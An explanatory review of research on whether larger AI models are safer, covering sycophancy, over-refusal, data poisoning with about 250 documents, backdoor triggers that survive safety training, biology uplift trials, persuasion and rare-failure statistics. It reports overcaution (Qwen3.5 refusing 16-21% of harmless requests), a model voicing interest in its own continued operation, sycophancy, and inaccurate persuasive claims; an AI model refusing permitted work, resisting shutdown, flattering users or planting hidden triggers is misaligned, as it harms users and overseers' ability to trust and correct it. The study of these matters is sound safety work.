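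Gemma's pattern doesn't hold for every model family, either. On the same prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 98.6% at 4 billion parameters, 99.1% at 27 billion and 98.9% at 122 billion. But it was also overcautious, refusing between 16% and 21% of harmless requests, while Gemma 3 27B refused almost none. The two companies seem to have balanced helpfulness and refusal differently, and that choice affected the scores more than a thirtyfold change in size.

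Google's larger Gemini model was more sycophantic than the smaller one in generation 2.5 but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini versions 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement with something false or wrong. A model judge scored each answer for sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5 (enthusiastic). In generation 2.5, the flagship Pro scored 1.94 and Flash scored 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash scored 1.53. Google does not publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison assumes from their place in the product range that Pro is larger than Flash.

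The improvement was uneven. On prompts that demanded praise for the user's intellect or ideas, with no safety instruction, the preview version of 3.0 Pro still scored 3.19 and 3.0 Flash 2.64. A short instruction to put truth before agreement made far more difference than the choice of model. It lowered the average score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16, a drop more than four times the largest gap between Pro and Flash. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 also shows that sycophancy can change greatly without a larger model.

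Keough's evidence is weaker than one would expect from nearly 9,000 graded answers. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested. The five people who also rated a sample were Keough, three members of his family and one other person, and their severity scores correlated only weakly with the judge's (about 0.23). A gap of 0.07 points between two models is too small to mean much when measured this way.

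Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeRBench* that safety rose with model size and then fell. They sent 1,128 harmful requests to 19 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and combined ten measures into an overall safety score out of 100. In the Qwen3 family, the score rose from 37 at 0.6 billion parameters to 71 at 14 billion and 76 at 30 billion, then fell to 54 at 235 billion.

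The combined score has oddities, such as counting long and dense answers as a sign of safety awareness, but simpler measures also improve and then worsen as model size increases. The 0.6-billion-parameter model failed to refuse explicitly 99% of the time, the 30-billion model 30% and the 235-billion model 80%. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's worse result to an "always-help" tendency, in which its reasoning leads it to treat a malicious request as reasonable.

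That may be right, but two other differences between the models make it hard to tell. The first is training. Alibaba trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and those with 14 billion or fewer, largely on the outputs of bigger models, while the 32-billion and 235-billion models went through the full post-training. This can't fully explain the scores, because the 32-billion model still scored a respectable 70. The second is how much of each model is used at once. The 30-billion and 235-billion models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token (3 billion and 22 billion respectively). By that count, the safest model in the family is one of the smaller ones, and the disappointing 235-billion model is smaller than the 32-billion one.

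In the DeepSeek-R1 series, Gao and colleagues found a rise throughout, from 34 at 1.5 billion parameters to 42 at 70 billion and 51 at 671 billion, though there was almost no change between 14 and 70 billion. The last increase is between the distilled copies and R1 itself, so it may have as much to do with training as with size.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept both images and text by sending them harmful combinations of the two in ten languages. Here too, bigger and newer Qwen models were safer overall, but they improved most in languages with plenty of training text. When the danger lay in the text rather than the image, the safety gap between those languages and ones with less training text widened. A developer who tested only in English would overestimate the safety gain for many users of other languages.

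### How much effort a larger model takes to correct

A failure that becomes more common with size is less worrying if it also becomes easier to fix. Canale, in a preprint from October 2026, tried to measure the second part directly. For each risk he defines a safety target, such as at most 10% false answers, and measures the effort a given training method needs to reach it. He then fits

B = aNˣ

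where B is the effort, N is the number of parameters, a sets the overall level and x is the exponent that matters. It shows how fast the effort grows with the model.

Canale compares this with a safety budget that grows in proportion to the model. If the exponent x is 1, a model ten times as large takes ten times the effort, and the correction uses the same share of the budget. If x is 0.5, it takes only about three times the effort, so the share falls by about two-thirds. If x is 1.5, it takes about 32 times the effort, and the share more than triples with every tenfold increase in size. For any exponent between 0 and 1, the correction takes more total effort as the model grows but a smaller share of the budget.

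Canale ran two preregistered studies, fixing his analysis and decision rules before he saw the results. The first used another team's published data on Pythia models that sort messages into spam and ordinary mail. That team had repeatedly attacked each model and trained it on the attacks. Canale calculated how much compute each of eight model sizes needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% or less.

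For the second study he ran the training himself, mainly on Qwen2.5. He used the same method at every size, training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. He counted the examples needed to reach each target and converted that count into compute. If a correction takes the same number of examples at every size, x is 1, because the compute per example grows in proportion to model size.

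The last column of the table shows what each fitted exponent implies for the largest model tested compared with the smallest.

| What the training had to correct | Increase in size | x | Plausible range | Increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on spam filters | 340 times | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 33 times |
| False answers | 144 times | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.8 times |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 144 times | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 11 times |
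| Agreement with the user | 144 times | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | 62 times |
| Hidden behaviour, trigger known | 28 times | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 29 times |
| Hidden behaviour, trigger unknown | 28 times | No estimate | No estimate | Most runs failed |

Canale only concludes that scaling helps if the whole range is below 0.9. The first three corrections meet this rule, but sycophancy does not, because its range allows for anything from a 13-fold to a 300-fold increase in effort. Its exponent in the table includes two extra training runs at 72 billion parameters, which he added after the first run at that size behaved erratically. Without them, the exponent was 0.89.

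The sycophancy result also shows why how often a model fails should be measured separately from how much effort the failure takes to correct. The plain 72-billion-parameter model agreed with the user 96% of the time, the highest rate of any size, yet in the two extra runs it reached the target with between 128 and 256 examples.

The hidden behaviour was a harmless phrase that Canale trained the model to produce in response to a certain trigger. When the later safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at all five model sizes. Without the trigger, the behaviour remained at four of the five sizes even after 4,096 examples. The difficulty came from not knowing the trigger, and a larger model did not help with that. The setup exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the safety training could counteract but not edit the part of the model that held the behaviour.

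Most of the advantage behind the favourable exponents comes from the smallest models, which lose other abilities during correction and so struggle to meet the target. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers is 0.63 and its range reaches 1.19. Larger models also start closer to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half each model's starting rate of false answers, the exponent rose to 0.57 and he could no longer conclude that scaling helps. He repeated the work on Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters and again got favourable exponents, but the one for risky preferences depended on the smallest model.

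There is also a mathematical reason to distrust exponents fitted to small models. Suppose that correcting one risk takes 99 units of effort at some starting size and grows with exponent x = 0.5, while correcting another takes one unit and grows with x = 1.2. A researcher who fitted the total effort on small models would find an exponent close to 0.5. In a model a thousand times as large, the second risk takes more effort than the first, and the combined exponent is about 0.9. In a model a million times as large, it is almost 1.2. Canale proves that the combined exponent rises with size for any such mixture, so a fit on small models will always underestimate how fast the effort grows in large ones. The proof assumes that the efforts add up, but his own results cast some doubt on that, because training against false answers also reduced risky preferences by 16 points.

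In this single-author preprint, Canale tests open models of at most 72 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions instead of conversations, and makes no claim about today's leading chatbots. He also leaves out the compute needed to find failures. In his own runs on models of 3 billion parameters and up, evaluation took between 45% and 71% of the computing time. If failures are rare, finding them could easily take more compute than repairing them.

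### Memorised, poisoned and missing text

Larger models memorize more of their training text word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a passage from the training data and checked whether they completed it exactly. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of exact completions by about 19 percentage points in a family of models ranging from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Models were also much more likely to complete a passage exactly if it occurred many times in the training data or if the prompt included more of it.

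The researchers deliberately sampled many repeated passages, so the 19-point figure does not apply to ordinary text. But a GPT-2 model trained on other data completed far fewer of the same passages, so the results reflect memory and not just good guessing. A home address or dangerous recipe repeated across hundreds of pages is therefore a greater safety concern than one that appears once. Developers add to the repetition when they favour high-quality sources, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3, and can reduce it by removing duplicates.

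Poisoning is the deliberate version of the same problem. Someone places documents on the web in the hope that a developer will collect them and that the resulting model will pick up a hidden behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 such documents were enough at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, so the poisoning worked on the largest model even though it saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

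An attacker's share of the data can therefore shrink as the dataset grows without making the attack less effective. These experiments tested only a simple behaviour, producing nonsense after a trigger phrase, and nobody has shown that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for much larger models or subtler behaviour. Canale cites a related study of later training, which tested models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoned examples. He also found that safety training rarely removes a hidden behaviour if the developers don't know its trigger, and ordinary tests before release would probably not include that trigger.

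Developers can also remove text from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. Because the models had the same size and design, this is one of the field's cleanest tests of changing data alone. The filtered models scored much lower on the dangerous subject and about as well as the others on general tests. The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material.

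That resistance matters most for open-weight models. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection in a product that searches the web.

O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results don't show how well filtering works as models grow. GPT-2 picked up some French from the tiny amount left in its training data, and a larger model may learn more from whatever a filter misses. It may also work out some of the missing knowledge from general chemistry and biology, which no developer would want to remove. Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that is hard to reconstruct. It can do little about sycophancy or bad advice in a crisis, because these don't depend on any particular set of documents.

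### Longer reasoning

Compute used while answering is the easiest quantity to isolate, because a researcher can change it without changing the model. Qwen3 has a switch that turns written reasoning on or off, which Gao and colleagues used to compare the two modes on the same harmful requests. With reasoning on, the 0.6-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter models gave riskier answers, while the mid-sized models gave safer ones, with more refusals and less usable detail.

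The effect of reasoning thus depends on the model. Gao and colleagues suggest that a mid-sized model uses the extra steps to recognise what the user wants. Across their 19 models, those that recognised harmful intent early tended to give much less risky answers, with a correlation of −0.95. The largest Qwen3 model recognised intent less often than the 30-billion-parameter one and gave more practical answers. Extra reasoning may simply have made it better at producing the kind of answer it was already going to give.

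Studies also disagree about the effect of longer reasoning, which is a more gradual change than turning reasoning on. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack. In many tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased, even though the models had not been trained on those attacks. There were exceptions, and OpenAI was testing its own models.

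In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, for instance because irrelevant details distracted them. In a test more directly about safety, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own continued operation when it reasoned for longer. This is weaker evidence than an answer that would hurt someone, because what a model writes about being switched off may not predict what it would do.

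These results are compatible if longer reasoning mainly strengthens whatever post-training has taught the model to consider. Longer reasoning would then give a model trained to check requests against rules more chances to notice a trick, and a model trained above all to be helpful more chances to find a way to help. Testing this would require varying post-training and reasoning length together, which no study here does.

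A model's written reasoning can be dangerous even when its answer is safe. Gao and colleagues point out that a model may plan an attack in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. If the product displays the reasoning, or an owner of an open-weight model reads it, the plan is exposed despite the refusal. In their data, the amount of harmful content in the reasoning correlated strongly with the risk of the final answer (0.92). Models with longer and denser responses tended to give somewhat less risky answers, but that comparison runs across different models and can't show what happens when one model reasons for longer.

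### Direction by type of risk

The evidence gives no single answer to whether larger models are safer. It is more consistent within some types of risk than others.

| Risk | As models grow | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a harmful request | Worse in Gemma 3, flat in Qwen3.5, better and then worse in Qwen3 | Deniz and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | Post-training differs between sizes and companies |
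| Failure under deliberate attack | Rarer after post-training, no trend without it | Ganguli and colleagues | Three sizes |
| Agreement with the user | More common in plain models; changed direction between Gemini generations | Perez and colleagues; Canale; Keough | Multiple-choice tests; a Gemini model as judge |
| False answers | Rarer in recent families, more common in 2021 | Canale; Deniz and colleagues | Models may have seen the public questions |
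| Verbatim recall of training text | More common | Carlini and colleagues | Sample favours repeated text |
| Poisoned training data | Number of documents needed stays about the same | Souly and colleagues | Simple behaviour, up to 13 billion parameters |

Wrong advice is the risk most likely to shrink with scale alone. But scaling also makes a plain model more inclined to agree with users, so it may confirm a user's false belief. Developers can correct this with little effort, but only if they know about it and decide to act. For misuse, developers' choices about refusal explain more of the differences between models than size does.

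The danger from misuse can still rise when a model's failure rate on a safety test stays flat. The expected harm is roughly the number of attempts times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. Suppose people make 10 million dangerous requests a year, and an old and a new model each answer one in 100,000 of them, or 100 in total. If 1% of the old model's answers would give an attacker real help and 20% of the new model's would, the number of seriously harmful answers rises from one to 20 a year. The developer would have to cut the new model's failure rate to one in 2 million to bring that number back to one.

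## Studies of what users can do with a more capable chatbot

Researchers use uplift studies to estimate how much a chatbot helps people complete a task. They randomly assign people to use either a chatbot or only ordinary tools such as a search engine, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. If 10% succeed without the chatbot and 15% succeed with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or a 1.5-fold increase in the success rate. Because the groups are assigned at random, a clear difference in results most likely comes from the chatbot.

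### What a quiz score leaves out

Testing a model on its own is much easier than studying what people can do with it, and models now do very well when tested alone. In a post published by the evaluation group METR (2026), an organiser of a large biology trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Leading models also match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test combining biology and programming that major AI companies use.

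A novice using a chatbot has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and, in a laboratory, do the work by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts that need only a computer. Fifty-seven novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and some could use mid-2025 models. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high.

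The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On most tests the best model scored higher alone than when a novice used it, so novices didn't get all the help the model could give. The uplift also depended on what the comparison group had. On a virology design task, where everyone received the key published paper, the models made no clear difference. That task had other problems, including an instruction the researchers left out by mistake, but the result makes sense if much of the models' usual value comes from finding the right source.

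Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, which is very few for such broad conclusions. The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that they got around any, because some of their questions may have been about ordinary biology that a safeguard should let through.

### A trial in a real laboratory

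*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little experience of it, mostly undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

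Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They used harmless materials for tasks that resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants could not ask other people for help. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests, so the trial measured what they could do for a novice, not how well a finished product would prevent misuse by one. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

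The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show that the models hindered people.

The trial also doesn't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The rate they saw was much lower, and they calculate that at that rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rates from 6.6% to 13.2%.

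The models look more helpful on measures of partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the internet group succeeded.

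After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 28% could do it with a model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The models could therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled the number who succeed. Hong and colleagues put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5%.

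The interval does make a very large effect from these models unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Mid-2025 models seem to have been well short of a fivefold uplift, at least for novices working alone.

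### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Models that beat virologists on written tests may have helped so little in the lab because lab work depends on practical skill that people can't get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

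The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Participants in this task had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting physical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials and only 12 finished, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

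Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate from the original count. This probably overstates the novices' ability a little, since people who picked the right plan may also have been more careful. Still, if all 60 who requested materials had received a good plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12.

The two explanations have different implications for newer models, because a better model can stop recommending the wrong materials but can't improve a user's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to show more uplift, which seems more likely than not on this evidence.

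Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so this remains a prediction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites work in which current models gave accurate guidance through a demanding virology procedure, but that work doesn't show what a novice would do with the guidance. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect, but almost all their participants had very little experience.

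### Persuasion: scale or post-training

Persuasion is much easier to study than laboratory work, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can recruit thousands of people online. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models in a conversation meant to persuade them of a political position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

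Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). To check that this came from scale, the researchers gave a range of open models the same post-training, and among these the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval that included zero.

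Post-training could make a bigger difference than a new generation of models. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the researchers treat the two as differing only in post-training. Based on the fitted line, achieving the same gain through scaling alone would take about 160 times the compute. At the recent growth rate of training compute, that would take three to four years.

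Scale probably explains much of the improvement in persuasion from very small models to today's, while post-training explains more of the differences among the leading ones. The largest model in the experiments had about 64,000 times the estimated compute of the smallest, and the line implies a gain of 7.6 points over that range, more than twice the gap between the two GPT-4o versions. The point about post-training is more useful for safety testing, because a developer that measured persuasion only when it trained a bigger model would have missed the GPT-4o change.

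Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This method raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with few resources could build such a system. That may be true, but their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a large one to select its replies.

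The simplest method was to tell the model to use facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Personalising the argument, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The models made more claims and got more of them wrong. The falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up gave no further gain.

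### Against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with human persuaders who had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
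|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had helped to choose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This cut the AI's lead over them from 6.0 to 4.1 points. These figures differ slightly from the table's because they come from a comparison that keeps each study's AI results separate.

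The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The experiment changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated, but it suggests that the AI's advantage came more from volume than from any special skill in argument. A developer could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive without changing the model, by limiting how much it writes on political subjects, though users who wanted a full answer would dislike that.

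The AI also outperformed human canvassers in a separate experiment that measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

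Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The AI's influence on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation does not seem to change people much in the long run. Nobody knows the effect of hundreds of conversations with the same chatbot, which is closer to how some people use one.

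These experiments also test only low-stakes effects, such as whether a chatbot changes someone's view of housing policy. Researchers can't ethically assign people in crisis at random to a chatbot that might encourage them to hurt themselves, so evidence about that risk has to come from ordinary use.

### Turning evidence into a threshold

Several developers have written capability thresholds. A threshold describes something a model might become able to do and the safeguards that should be in place when it can. In biology, the threshold is usually whether the model would substantially help someone with little training make a weapon.

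Model tests are most useful for ruling out that a chatbot could turn a novice into an expert. A model that does worse than experts on every relevant test is unlikely to do so. METR notes that companies could rely on this argument until recently, but models now beat experts on most of the tests. A high score doesn't settle whether a model could turn a novice into an expert, because Hong and colleagues showed that novices may be able to put little of the model's knowledge into practice. The developer can then run a human trial or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

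Anthropic relied on both trial evidence and precaution for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices with the model did notably better on tasks about acquiring a biological weapon in Anthropic's own trials, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it had not established that the model needed the stricter safeguards but could no longer rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI relied more clearly on precaution when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

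A more recent trial shows how weak such evidence can be. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or the existing Kimi K3 to plan a dangerous biological task, without doing any laboratory work. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance. With one success in ten, the true share of novices who could score above zero with Beam might be as high as 45%. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

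Unlike the study by Hong and colleagues, the comparison with Kimi K3 also measures what Beam adds beyond a model people can already use, which is relevant to whether releasing Beam makes things worse. But if every company compares its new model with the latest rival, the risk can grow without any single release appearing to be the cause. Five releases in a row that each raise a novice's chances by 20% would multiply them by about 2.5.

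A threshold also needs a rule for who has to prove their case when results are unclear, because that rule may decide the outcome more often than the data do. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that doubled a novice's odds of success, and ran a trial like that of Hong and colleagues. If the model really did double them, the trial would still find no significant difference about two times in three, and a developer that took this as an all-clear would wrongly skip the safeguards. A developer that instead required the trial to rule out a doubling would have had to add safeguards in 2025, since the interval reached 2.62.

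Large trials also take too long to run before every release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of building a leading biology test, but it took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and companies often have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using cheaper model tests for each release in between.

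METR also wants companies to build safeguards before any trial shows that they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop and improve with use. Companies would therefore need an early trigger for starting the work and a later one for having the safeguards ready. The six-monthly schedule only makes sense if the developer can tighten safeguards on a model after releasing it. Developers can't do this with open weights, so they would have to run the trial before release.

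## Why small tests miss rare dangerous answers

Tests of the model alone cost far less than a laboratory trial, but they are small. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a test might cover thousands of examples, while a released model might handle billions of queries a day.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer tests 3,000 prompts and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, each answer is safe with probability 1 − p, and all 3,000 are safe with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

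(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 3,000 × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. For any large test without failures, the bound is about three divided by the number of prompts. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million answers without a failure.

If the chatbot fails once in a million answers, as in the earlier rollout example, this test would have about a 0.3% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰). At a billion answers a day, the chatbot would produce about 1,000 failures daily. Even if the developer repeated the test 200 times with fresh prompts, there would be a better than even chance of finding none.

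*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day at a failure rate of one in a million, which produces an average of one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one harmful answer on any given day is 63%, not 100%, because some days have several and others have none.

The upper bound and the 0.3% both assume that the prompts are a random sample of real use and that the results are independent, meaning one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. The estimate of 1,000 a day depends only on the average rate being right, because clustering doesn't change the average. Test sets often break the independence assumption. If the 3,000 prompts are really 30 requests in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent results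 and the upper bound is nearly 10%. In practice, wordings of the same request don't always get the same result, so the true bound would be between the original one and 10%.

Grading errors matter too. If the grader, whether a person or a model, misses half of the dangerous answers, the upper bound doubles to one in 500. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a developer looking for a one-in-a-million failure would have to read about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure.

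### One prompt, many answers

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model calculates, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a dangerous answer on another. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces a specified output on one attempt. A tester who sees a single refusal cannot tell whether the elicitation probability of a dangerous answer is zero or 1%.

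Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. For each request, they first collected one answer, with the model always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
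| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer but are ten points apart after 10,000.

The figures in the last column are very sensitive to grading errors. If the grading model wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear to have received a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader was much more accurate than that, since even if all the flagged answers from that model were false alarms, the error rate would be only about one in 50,000. False alarms could be more common with other models, which word their refusals differently, but they are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

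### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use elicitation probabilities to predict failures that a small test would miss. With a method developed largely at Anthropic, they measure how quickly the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows, and assume that the pattern continues.

The developer first estimates the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, for instance by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones. It then converts each p into a score:

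ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to −2.22 at one in 10,000 and 0.37 at 50%. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%.

Next, the developer takes the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top one, two in 1,000 score at least as high as the second, and so on. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line, with slope a and intercept b, to the logarithms of these fractions against the scores. To forecast the risk among n prompts, they extend the line to Q, the score that only one prompt in n reaches. Their equation (4) is

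log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer, so Q rises with n. The paper's equation (5) has log n − b instead of log n + b, which seems to be a sign error. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the same method and uses the plus sign. The last step converts Q back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

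Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000. These invented figures give a line with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, although the real method would use ten points instead of two. There is also a shortcut, because a straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here −log p falls from 6 to 4 in base 10, so the factor is two-thirds.

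| Number of prompts | Highest p as a power of ten | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | One in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | One in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹ | 6.5% (forecast) |

The same line would give about 99% at 1,000 prompts if the sign were used as printed, but the measured value there is one in 10,000. An ordinary test of these 1,000 prompts, with one answer each, would almost certainly have found no dangerous answers.

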